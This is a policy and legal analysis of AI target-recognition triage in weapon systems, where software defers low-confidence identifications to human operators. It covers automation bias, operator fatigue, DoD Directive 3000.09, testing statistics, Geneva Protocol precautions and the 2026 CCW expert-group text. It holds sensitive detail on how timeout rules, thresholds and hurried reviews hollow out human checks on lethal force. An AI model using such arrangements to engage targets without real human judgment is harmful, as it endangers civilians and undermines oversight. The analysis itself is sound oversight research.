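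If operators reacted the same way, they would dismiss more real targets as harmless. That might spare some civilians, but it could get people killed when the target is about to fire. How doctors decide on treatment is weak evidence for which way operators would err. But the experiment does show that a military can't measure how well operators work alone and assume they will do as well on referrals. The learning-to-defer rule therefore needs figures from operators who know the software has deferred.

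### A queue of hard cases

Triage gives operators a misleading picture of the software's accuracy. In the worked example, the software labels 95% of all targets correctly but only 64% of those it refers. An operator who sees only referrals may decide the software is poor and reject correct labels, while one who has heard only the overall figure may trust the referred labels too much. A unit can reduce both risks by telling operators how often the referred labels are correct.

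The queue can also contain a disproportionate share of objects from classes that were rare in the training images, because software is often least confident about them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. About 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. In a target recognition system, a rarely photographed type of launcher could be overrepresented in the queue in the same way.

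Pesenti and colleagues tested how an unbalanced queue affects people by having 226 online participants sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Participants recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, 62% when 90% were, and 79% when 10% were. They were also less accurate on non-smooth galaxies when those were the majority.

A likely explanation is the "test-taker's effect", in which students who have marked B five times in a row start to doubt that the next answer can also be B. In the lopsided queues, participants who had given the same answer many times in a row were more often wrong when they switched. They did not know the true mix and received no feedback, so telling operators what mix to expect might help.

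Research on visual search has found the opposite pattern. People miss more of the objects they are looking for when those objects appear in no more than about 10% of images. Pesenti and colleagues cite examples from airport security and breast cancer screening. The task may explain the difference. Deciding whether a marked vehicle is a tank resembles sorting galaxies, but looking for civilians near the tank is a search. An operator could therefore become too suspicious of a common label and still overlook a rare bystander in the same image.

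These experiments were too short to measure whether operators lose skill over months of reviewing only referrals. There is reason to expect some loss, because people who never see ordinary tanks and trucks get little practice at recognising what is normal. They would also be poorly prepared to take over if the software failed. But difficult cases can be good practice if operators later learn the right answer. Pesenti and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people felt more capable and more satisfied with deferred cases than with randomly chosen ones.

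A unit could mix easy images and test cases with known answers into the queue. This would give operators practice and let the unit calculate their d′. In the capacity example, with 10 referrals an hour and capacity for 15, one test case an hour would fit easily, though waits would get a little longer.

### Fatigue and changing accuracy

Operators can also get better or worse during a shift. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a 2020 study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% by late morning. In the galaxy experiment, however, accuracy stayed level over the 150 images.

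Mou and colleagues adapted the learning-to-defer rule to such changes. Their version compares the software's chance of being right with the operator's chance at that moment. A neural network estimates the operator's chance, partly from whether the operator's recent answers were correct. If the software has a 0.80 chance of labelling a vehicle correctly and a rested operator has a 0.85 chance, the system refers the vehicle to the operator. If the operator's chance has fallen to 0.75 by the end of the shift, the software decides an identical case itself.

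The method beat ordinary learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and online hate speech, but only with simulated experts. For the photographs, the simulation used the accuracy curves of real people who had labelled such images. Nine of these people passed the dataset's attention checks, yet their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

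In a weapon system, the same rule would reduce human involvement when operators are tired. Under engagement triage, it could let the software attack the example vehicle on a 0.80 chance of being right, unless the system also applied the cost-weighted rule. A commander who learns that an operator is tired should bring in a rested one or have the system hold fire.

The method also depends on feedback on the operator's recent answers, which a unit in combat often lacks. Test cases would supply some of it, as long as they resemble the real referrals.

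### Keeping review from becoming a formality

Critics of human review say that operators end up approving whatever the software shows them. In the West Point experiment, cadets resisted wrong advice more than nine times in ten, which suggests that this is not inevitable. But the cadets could check the answer against a guide, had no queue and knew they were in an experiment. In practice a review can involve very little, as in the reported 20-second checks of Lavender's targets.

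More time helps operators if the image shows enough to identify the target. In an earlier version of the virtual reality task, described in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), 40 soldiers took 15.7 seconds on average to decide and misjudged 7% of the figures with a clear camouflage pattern. For the 2024 version, Gardony and colleagues added a points display and a small chance that an enemy would shoot first. Soldiers then took 3.3 seconds and misjudged 27% of the clear figures. The two experiments used different soldiers and distances, so speed may not account for the whole increase in errors.

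For patterns that were an almost even blend of friendly and enemy camouflage, soldiers were wrong about half the time in both versions. Extra seconds did not help because there was almost nothing in the patterns to tell the two sides apart. In an older ship-identification experiment, reviewed by See and colleagues, accuracy was likewise no better with eight seconds than with two. A unit should therefore find out how long its operators need for its own images and when extra time stops helping.

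When the image is not enough to identify the target, operators need information that the software lacks, such as a view from another sensor or a report that the enemy is moving its wounded by truck. Suppose half of the 36 wrong labels among the referrals come from decoys that also fool people. An operator who sees only the same image and catches three in four of the other errors will catch about 14 and miss 22. A heat sensor that exposes the decoys could reduce the misses to nine. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that supports this approach, finding that designs work best against automation bias when they make people think critically and check the machine's output independently. Complicated explanations of that output can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

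Operators can also judge the image before they see the software's label. The wildlife and hospital experiments both support hiding a doubtful prediction, but never showing it wastes information when the software is right in 64% of the cases it refers. A compromise is to record the operator's own answer, then reveal the label and send the case to a second person if the two disagree. In the aircraft experiments, participants answered before seeing the label, but no comparison group saw the label first, so the results do not show how much the order helped.

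Such a procedure need not take much time. The first operator in the example disagrees with the software on 33 of 100 referrals. If that operator receives 10 referrals an hour and each second review takes four minutes, another person would spend about 13 minutes an hour reviewing the disagreements.

The authorising officer is harder to protect under identification triage. Nobody can hide the label from an officer whose task is to approve a strike on a "tank", and 98% of the labels that pass the threshold in the example are right. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has approved 49 correct labels in a row is therefore less likely to notice that the fiftieth is wrong. One remedy is to have another analyst label a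 random sample of the high-scoring images without seeing the software's answer, and have the officer wait for that result before approving those strikes.

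## What the US directive on autonomous weapons requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main US rule on how far a weapon may act without an operator. It does not mention confidence scores or deferral thresholds, so whether it permits a triage scheme depends on how its general definitions and duties apply to the scheme.

### Which version applies

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists January 2023 as its latest update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive again. The memorandum also required a review every year.

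A search of official and news sources up to 2 December 2026 found no new version of the directive, although the Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published that day, reports target dates for a new military command for drones and robots, none of which concerns the directive. The latest version available for analysis is therefore the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

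### "Designed to allow"

The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be "designed to allow" the people who command or operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any use of force. Because this requirement applies to the weapon's design, a weapon with a clear screen, a way to pause and enough time for review can meet it even if a hurried crew uses none of them.

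The directive also covers how the weapons are used. People who authorise or operate them must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The armed services must certify that operators have trained to exercise appropriate judgment. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or field, must use each system consistently with its design, testing and training. If the Pentagon tested a triage system with four-minute reviews and a unit cuts them to 72 seconds, the unit may breach the directive even though nobody has altered the weapon.

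The sentence covers "commanders and operators" and "the use of force" but does not state that a person must judge each target. Supporters of engagement triage rely on the fact that a commander who chooses the area, the duration and the classes of target exercises some judgment over force.

The glossary doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States called it a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. The United States also said that human judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of each engagement.

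There is a good case for this flexibility, because a Patriot crew with one minute to decide cannot review a target as thoroughly as analysts planning a strike on a warehouse. The same review requirement for both would be too strict for the crew or too lax for the analysts. But the flexibility also leaves outsiders almost no way to show that a given level of judgment is too low. A commander could call a 20-second check appropriate, and nothing in the directive's wording would contradict that. The US delegation's remark about an operator who reflexively presses a button does suggest a minimum. An operator whose d′ is zero, meaning they cannot tell wrong labels from right ones, falls below it.

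Dan Saxon, a legal scholar, argued in his essay *A Human Touch* that the growing speed of autonomous weapons would give people less and less opportunity to exercise the judgment the directive calls for. The Patriot shootdowns and the capacity example both support his argument, at least when the enemy controls the pace of the fighting.

Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 revision for requiring human judgment rather than "meaningful human control", the phrase many governments use in the UN talks. A person can exercise one without the other. A commander may judge an attack carefully before launch but be unable to stop the weapon when a bus drives up. An operator with full control of every shot may approve them all without thinking. A triage scheme can fail in either way, so a standard that requires only judgment or only control does not cover both failures.

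### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

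Under the glossary, a specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. A commander who tells the software to attack anything scored above 0.9 for "T-72" has therefore named a type of target without selecting a group. This defeats the easiest argument for calling engagement triage semi-autonomous, which is that the commander selected the targets in advance. If an operator instead sees six tanks on a road and orders an attack on that column, a missile may use target recognition to find them after launch and still count as semi-autonomous. The crew's tactics must then make it as likely as possible that those six are the only targets in the seeker's view.

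| Arrangement | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full checking | Semi-autonomous | An operator selects each target |
| Identification triage inside a weapon system | Semi-autonomous | The software identifies, but a person still selects |
| Identification triage in separate analysis software | Probably outside the directive | The software is not part of a weapon system |
| Engagement triage | Autonomous | The software selects the high-scoring targets |
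| Attack with human veto | Operator-supervised autonomous | The system engages unless a person stops it |

The directive's rules for autonomous weapons also cover systems that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so they apply to an engagement triage system regardless of the share of targets it refers to an operator. A system that referred 99 targets in 100 would still select the remaining one itself.

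A timeout rule can change the classification too. Suppose a system refers every target to an operator but attacks if nobody answers within two minutes. The system then engages some targets that no operator has selected, so it has an autonomous mode.

Identification triage fits the semi-autonomous category fairly well. A semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets, cue operators to them and prioritise the ones they select, as long as operators keep control over the decision to select targets. Having an officer approve each strike seems to meet this condition, but the definition doesn't set a minimum amount of time or evidence for the decision. An officer who approves 50 labels in 50 seconds has formally selected 50 targets, even though every reason for choosing them came from the software.

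It is also not entirely clear who counts as the operator. The glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, and an officer who approves strikes from a headquarters may operate neither. The crew that launches the weapon might then have to select the target, though they may have received only coordinates. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions while keeping their basic structure. A good first update could be to clarify the meaning of "select".

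The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review that autonomous weapons need, but it requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force for both. An officer who approves target labels without evidence is therefore still a problem under the directive, even when the weapon is correctly classified as semi-autonomous.

### Software outside the directive

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. It may therefore not cover a surveillance drone or the command-post program that labels its images, even if an aircraft strikes a labelled vehicle ten minutes later. The same software, with the same confidence threshold, would be covered if a manufacturer built it into a missile. The directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system", so its scope depends on that document.

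The directive's scope may exclude the kind of system for which identification triage saves the most labour. Some limit is necessary, though, because mapping software shouldn't need a weapons review.

Softer guidance still applies there. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Most of their teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

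Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring still matter for triage, because a threshold that works on the first day can fail once targets become rare. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the survey, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and do not have the status of a department instruction.

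A proposal in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports or influences decisions on the use of force, including target development and recommendations to engage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would narrow the gap by covering identification triage whether or not the software belongs to a weapon.

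### When the weapon must stop or ask

Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) comes closest to a rule on referrals. Testing, training and doctrine must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within time, area and other limits consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within those limits must end it or obtain operator input before continuing.

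Suppose a commander orders that a person check every identification scored below 0.9. If no one answers a referral, the weapon cannot attack within the commander's limits, so it has to hold fire, end the engagement or repeat the request. Programming it to attack after a timeout would violate the directive.

If the order is to consult the operator and attack if no answer comes within two minutes, an attack by default matches the commander's intention, and the paragraph doesn't prevent it. The paragraph also doesn't require a weapon to refer a target to the operator when its confidence score is low. If the commander intended attacks at a score of 0.6, a weapon that attacks at 0.6 within its area and time limits complies. The paragraph requires a weapon to stay within its commander's limits but sets no minimum for them, so any minimum has to come from the law, the rules of engagement or the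 officials who approve the weapon.

Limits on time and area protect a confidence threshold from changes in prevalence. If few vehicles in a town are targets, a boundary that ends a drone's mission at the town's edge prevents errors without changing the software.

The paragraph is also relevant to accidents like the F-18 shootdown of 2003, when an order meant only as preparation led the system to fire. That was nine years before the first directive, but under the glossary it would be an "unintended engagement". The glossary also lists human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming and decoys as possible causes of a weapon's "failure". A manufacturer therefore cannot treat an operator's misunderstanding of the settings as outside its responsibility.

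### What the operator has to see

The directive sets three requirements for a weapon's interface so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for instance by showing clearly which actions are theirs and which are the system's. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

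In a triage system, the current threshold and the timeout rule are surely part of the system's status. If the screen must make clear which actions the system performs, it should also mark which labels a person has checked and which the system accepted on their confidence score alone. Without that mark, an officer approving a strike on a "tank" could assume an analyst had looked at the image.

The directive doesn't settle whether the officer must also see the image. On a narrow reading, the three conditions are all that is required, and a screen that shows "tank, 0.97, unchecked" in large letters meets them. On a wider reading, the requirement depends on the purpose of those conditions, and an officer who has only a label and a score is not informed. The wider reading better fits the directive's wording about informed decisions.

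The display that Gardony and colleagues tested was easy to read, but it made soldiers less cautious about distant figures. So a developer would have to test how a display changes operators' decisions as well as whether they understand it.

The hardware and software must also rely on technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit. For triage, a useful record would include each change to the threshold, the time spent on each referral and the result of any test cases in the queue. An auditor could then see whether a unit that reports a threshold of 0.9 is rushing its reviews.

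### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

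Before development, the officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and keeps engagements within the intended limits. They also verify that the design and the planned use, including the "target selection and engagement logic", account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In engagement triage, that logic is largely the threshold and the timeout rule, so the officials have good reason to examine both. Before fielding, they need demonstrations that the system does what its designers promised, tests under realistic conditions, a full legal review and arrangements to monitor changes in the environment and the data.

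Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, by engaging materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on deployment;
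- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

A drone that searches for trucks behind enemy lines and attacks those scored above 0.9 fits none of these exemptions and needs both rounds of approval. A gun that protects a base from incoming drones could use the same scheme without review if operators can stop it in time. The exemption would not cover using the gun against soldiers approaching on foot.

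Operators can stop the system in time only if it attacks slowly enough. In the capacity example, the software made 500 identifications an hour, and 90% scored above the threshold. If each of those led to an attack, the gun would fire 450 times an hour, or once every eight seconds. One supervisor could hardly judge every shot at that rate. A system should not be called "operator-supervised" if its only protection against a wrong attack is a veto that nobody has time to use.

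The exemption for defence makes sense where an attack leaves little time to respond and a missed missile could kill everyone at the base. But it waives the extra review for weapons used in the conditions in which Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft. Exempt weapons must still meet the general rules on judgment, testing and interfaces, and the Pentagon's acquisition guidance must require a written record of why a weapon qualifies for the exemption.

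After approval, a modified weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures go beyond what the officials approved. The list does not mention settings. If the officials approved a weapon for thresholds of 0.95 and above, a unit that lowers the threshold to 0.75 is operating outside the approval. If the approval named no threshold, the unit could argue that it had made no substantial change. The officials could prevent this dispute by writing a minimum threshold and a permitted timeout rule into every approval.

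In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The basic rule on human judgment still applies under a waiver, but the waiver removes the procedure senior officials use to check compliance. Congress has since legislated on notification of such waivers, and the legislation database AGORA summarises the provision in its entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

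### What testing can prove

The directive requires "rigorous" testing but gives no acceptable error rate or number of trials. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so other documents may contain figures. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. This is the same trade-off between harm and benefit as in the cost-weighted rule, but the directive gives no ratio.

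Statistics can show how much testing a given error rate would take. If the true error rate is e and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in n trials is

(1 − e)ⁿ

A weapon with a 1% error rate has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, of completing 300 trials without an error, and a weapon with a higher error rate has a lower probability. Engineers therefore say that 300 error-free trials support an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. That confidence describes the test and is unrelated to the software's scores.

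| Independent trials, all without error | Error rate the result supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Below 26% |
| 30 | Below 10% |
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |

At a harm-to-benefit ratio of 99, the cost-weighted rule allows an error rate of 1%, and 300 error-free trials are just enough to support that rate. At a ratio of 999, the military would need about 3,000 error-free trials. If one error occurs during testing, it takes 473 trials to support a rate below 1%.

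For engagement triage, the trials must consist of identifications that score above the threshold, because those lead to attacks without a check. In the worked example, 2% of these identifications were wrong. A system with that error rate would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing 300 trials without an error. But even a system with an error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would fail 78% of such tests by making at least one error.

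The trials have to be independent, but images from one flight are not, because they share the weather, the viewing angle and often the vehicles. Suppose a test uses 300 images from ten flights, and the software tends to get all the images from a flight right or all of them wrong. The test then provides little more information than ten trials would, and ten error-free trials support only the claim that the error rate is below 26%.

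The result also holds only for the tested conditions. If 30 of the 300 images show towns, only those 30 test the software in towns, and they are compatible with an error rate of almost 10% there. The error rate also depends on how common targets are. Suppose half of the objects in the test were targets and the true error rate among high-scoring identifications was 1%. Where only 5% of objects are targets, about 16% of the same software's high-scoring identifications would be wrong, even if every vehicle looked just as it did in the test.

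Simulation can produce thousands of trials cheaply, and the directive calls for the Pentagon to test later software changes with automated tools whenever feasible. But the networks that Rainey and colleagues trained on simulated radar images mislabelled many real ones, so even many simulated successes may be weak evidence of how a system will perform on the battlefield.

Weapons must also work against adaptive enemies who take realistic countermeasures. Past trials can't cover a decoy that the enemy has not yet built. The directive addresses this with monitoring, more testing after changes in the system or its environment, and software that engineers can reprogram quickly. Reprogramming helps against a new decoy, but the 300 trials tested the old software. The Pentagon has to test the new version too, and it may have little time to do so during a war.

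None of these trials measures the operators' performance. A test of the referrals would need trained people who receive the cases at the pace of a real operation and know that the software has deferred. The review before fielding requires a demonstration that the interface, training and doctrine allow appropriate judgment. An honest demonstration for triage would report how many wrong labels the operators caught and how many correct ones they rejected.

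### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance on how US forces choose what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV published Bloomberg's account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a person initiates actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

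In the veto arrangement, which the directive calls operator-supervised autonomy, AI initiates an attack and a person monitors it. The directive already permits such weapons, subject to review or an exemption, so the doctrine doesn't contradict it. But the doctrine shows that military planners expect the arrangement to spread beyond the defence of bases and ships. As Bloomberg describes it, the chapter discusses a possible future and does not order anyone to build such systems. It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

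The Pentagon replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Taken literally, this statement excludes engagement triage at present. It is stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons, so it describes a practice that an official could change without violating the directive. The statement is also compatible with identification triage, because accepting a label without checking it may not count as a critical decision.

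### What a new directive might change

The White House memorandum gives few details about the update it ordered. The new directive must respect the chain of command and support AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. A person who watches the attacks and can stop them has that ability, as does one who approves each target beforehand. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force or tell the secretary to drop the requirement for it.

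A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the dangers of any change that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Shorter testing is the more immediate worry for triage, because a scheme that skips checks needs good evidence about the errors above its threshold, and the hundreds of independent trials needed to gather it take time.

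Some in Congress want to put the standard into law. A U.S. Senate (2026) draft would require the secretary to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and consistently monitor AI-enabled autonomous weapons. This is stricter in one respect than the directive, which requires only that weapons be designed to allow judgment and so can be met even if a crew approves everything. To ensure that people exercise judgment, the secretary would have to find out what crews do with their referrals. The draft keeps the word "appropriate", so the dispute about how much judgment is enough would continue.

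According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the House version of the annual defence bill would also require the Pentagon to update the directive, but its instructions are less detailed and more deferential to the department. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill.

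## What international law and the UN talks require

A new directive could change how the Pentagon approves weapons, but US forces would still have to obey the law of armed conflict. The most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that more than 170 states have joined. The United States has not joined, but it accepts some of the same rules as customary law, which binds states even if they haven't joined the treaty. The Protocol sets no numerical threshold for how sure an attacker must be.

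### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 sets out what "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection;
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm;
- refrain from attacks that they expect to breach the rule of proportionality;
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive.

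In written evidence on AI in weapons systems, Breeze (2023) describes the duty to take precautions as customary law, so it also matters for states that are not party to the Protocol.

The legality of identification triage depends on what counts as "feasible". Several older weapons protocols define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including the military ones. In the capacity example, checking everything took 34 operators, while checking only the referrals took four. A brigade under attack with four analysts can therefore fairly argue that it couldn't check everything. That argument is weaker for a headquarters planning next week's strikes, which has more time to check.

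According to Wolf, in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, systems that propose targets to a human can still contribute to attacks on civilians. The law requires precautions to reduce that risk. Even if an officer approves the target, someone must have taken the feasible steps to find out whether the label "tank" is right. If a recent image is on file and the officer has five minutes, looking at it is one of those steps, even when the confidence score is 0.98.

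The difficulty with engagement triage is when verification happens. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides the duty to verify targets into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character and singling out the individual target. A drone might search ten kilometres of front line for an hour and attack anything scored above 0.95 for "tank". Before launch, the commander can decide that enemy tanks are military objectives. Testing covers much of the reliability assessment, but not the reliability of a particular image in the weather at the time. During the flight, the software gathers the information and singles out the vehicle.

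Sari concludes that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object selected, so nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon. Engagement triage may still be lawful, because the software might carry out the rest of the verification well enough. But the commander cannot assume that setting the threshold completes the verification.

A defender of engagement triage could answer that the commander did decide on the attack, if "attack" means the whole mission. Suppose the drone strikes six vehicles in its hour. If the mission is one attack, the commander planned it and could verify the targets by studying the area and the latest intelligence. If each strike is a separate attack, no person decided on the fourth one. The Protocol's definition of attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" fits both readings.

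The duty to cancel an attack is harder to reconcile with the broad reading, because it applies when something "becomes apparent" and under engagement triage no person is looking at the high-scoring targets. Artillery crews also fire at places they can't see, but somebody has normally chosen those coordinates based on information about what was there.

### What the law requires in case of doubt

Under Article 50, if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52 covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not.

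These rules fit some recognition errors better than others. Article 52 applies well to a pick-up that may be carrying mortar shells, because pick-ups are normally civilian and the doubt concerns how people are using this one. It fits less well when a shape may be either a tank or a tractor, because the doubt is about what the object is, but the general duty to verify covers that case. There is no such gap for people, because Article 50 covers any doubt about whether someone is a civilian.

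Neither presumption covers soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, because they are not civilians. Other rules protect them.

Governments disagree about how much doubt triggers the rule in Article 50 of the Protocol. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops.

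The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to deny that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised it to require people who plan or decide on attacks to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The revision brought US policy closer to the Protocol, but it does not specify how strongly the information must point to a military objective.

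### Can doubt be a number?

These rules do not specify a probability at which doubt begins, so a deferral threshold such as 0.90 cannot be read directly from them. Taken literally, "doubt" would cover a target with a 0.999 probability of being military, and no army could fight under that reading. "Substantial doubt" could begin at 0.95 or at 0.80. The American test depends on what the information indicates, which might mean any probability above even odds.

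There is still a case for choosing a number. An officer who approves strikes with a 2% error rate accepts that rate whether or not anyone writes it down, but writing it down lets others check and dispute it. Programmers also need a number, because they cannot code "substantial" without deciding where it starts.

A fixed confidence threshold is a problem when people treat it as sufficient, partly because doubt can come from facts that the score does not reflect, such as a drop in the proportion of real targets among the objects the system sees, or a report that the enemy is moving its wounded by truck.

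Under Article 57, it also matters whether the attacker could feasibly learn more, which no score can measure. Suppose two vehicles each have a true probability of 0.97 of being an enemy rocket launcher. One stands in a depot, where a second drone could look at it in ten minutes. The other is raising its launch tubes towards a friendly base. Both pass a threshold of 0.95, but the law would very likely require a second look at the vehicle in the depot and not at the one about to fire.

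An error that is unlikely in one attack can become likely over many. An officer may feel no real doubt about a target when the chance of error is 2%, but over 50 such attacks, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong target is 64%. In the worked example, a commander who lets the software attack all 900 high-scoring targets should expect 18 wrong attacks, although no single target looks doubtful. Articles 50 and 52 concern doubt about a person or an object, so they don't obviously limit this kind of error. Article 57 is more helpful, because a planner who expects 18 errors has a reason to look for feasible ways to prevent them.

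A rule that treats a low confidence score as enough to establish doubt, without letting a high score alone remove it, would avoid most of these problems. A score below the deferral threshold would then be one trigger for human review, alongside new intelligence or a move into a town.

The same reasoning applies to the timeout rule. If the system attacks a person because nobody answered a referral, the attack goes ahead despite doubt about that person's status, which is the reverse of what Article 50 requires. An incoming missile is different because, once the system has identified it correctly, there is no question of civilian status. The crew of the British Tornado died because the system misidentified their aircraft as a missile.

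### What the expert group agreed in 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, limits weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Since 2017, a group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the convention. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. As Articles of War's *Human Responsibility Retained* summarises them, international humanitarian law (IHL) applies fully, and humans cannot delegate responsibility for complying with it to machines. The principles are not a treaty, and they don't specify how much a person has to do, so a commander who only sets a threshold could claim to follow them, as could one who approves every target.

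From 2024 to 2026 the group tried to go further, spending 30 days in formal meetings on a draft by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. It adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The wording of the central requirement kept changing. A November 2024 version called human control and judgement essential, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. ThePrint reported that by March 2026 the phrase was "context appropriate human judgment and control". By September it was "control and human judgment".

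A week later, In den Bosch presented the adopted text at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. He said the text requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and specifies how people exercise "such control and human judgment". Under the mandate, the text's elements do not prejudge what kind of instrument might follow, so they create no binding rule on their own.

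Delegations argued over the change of word order in the final week. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records Israel's objection that "human judgment and control", as a single phrase, suggests continuing human control of a running system. Israel wanted to leave room for judgment exercised through design, operational limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the system. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a weapon may need. By contrast, the campaign group Human Rights Watch asked in its statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), for the word "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control".

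The new wording makes it easier to count a triage threshold as a form of control, since software can apply a threshold without anyone watching. This is an inference, though. Greece preferred the old wording but supported the new one because it understood the text to mean that humans exercise the control.

The July draft contained more practical detail. Human Rights Watch lists the draft's main measures as a responsible chain of command; limits on such things as time, space, target type and number of engagements; a way to deactivate the weapon; and assurances that only a human can change the target and mission parameters. The last measure would matter for a busy unit if its system lowered its own deferral threshold whenever the queue of referrals grew. If the threshold counts as a mission parameter, only a human could lower it.

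Some form of that measure seems to have survived, since on the last day Türkiye recorded its understanding that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised. The rest of the July draft is an unreliable guide to the outcome because UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, one day before adoption, and Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

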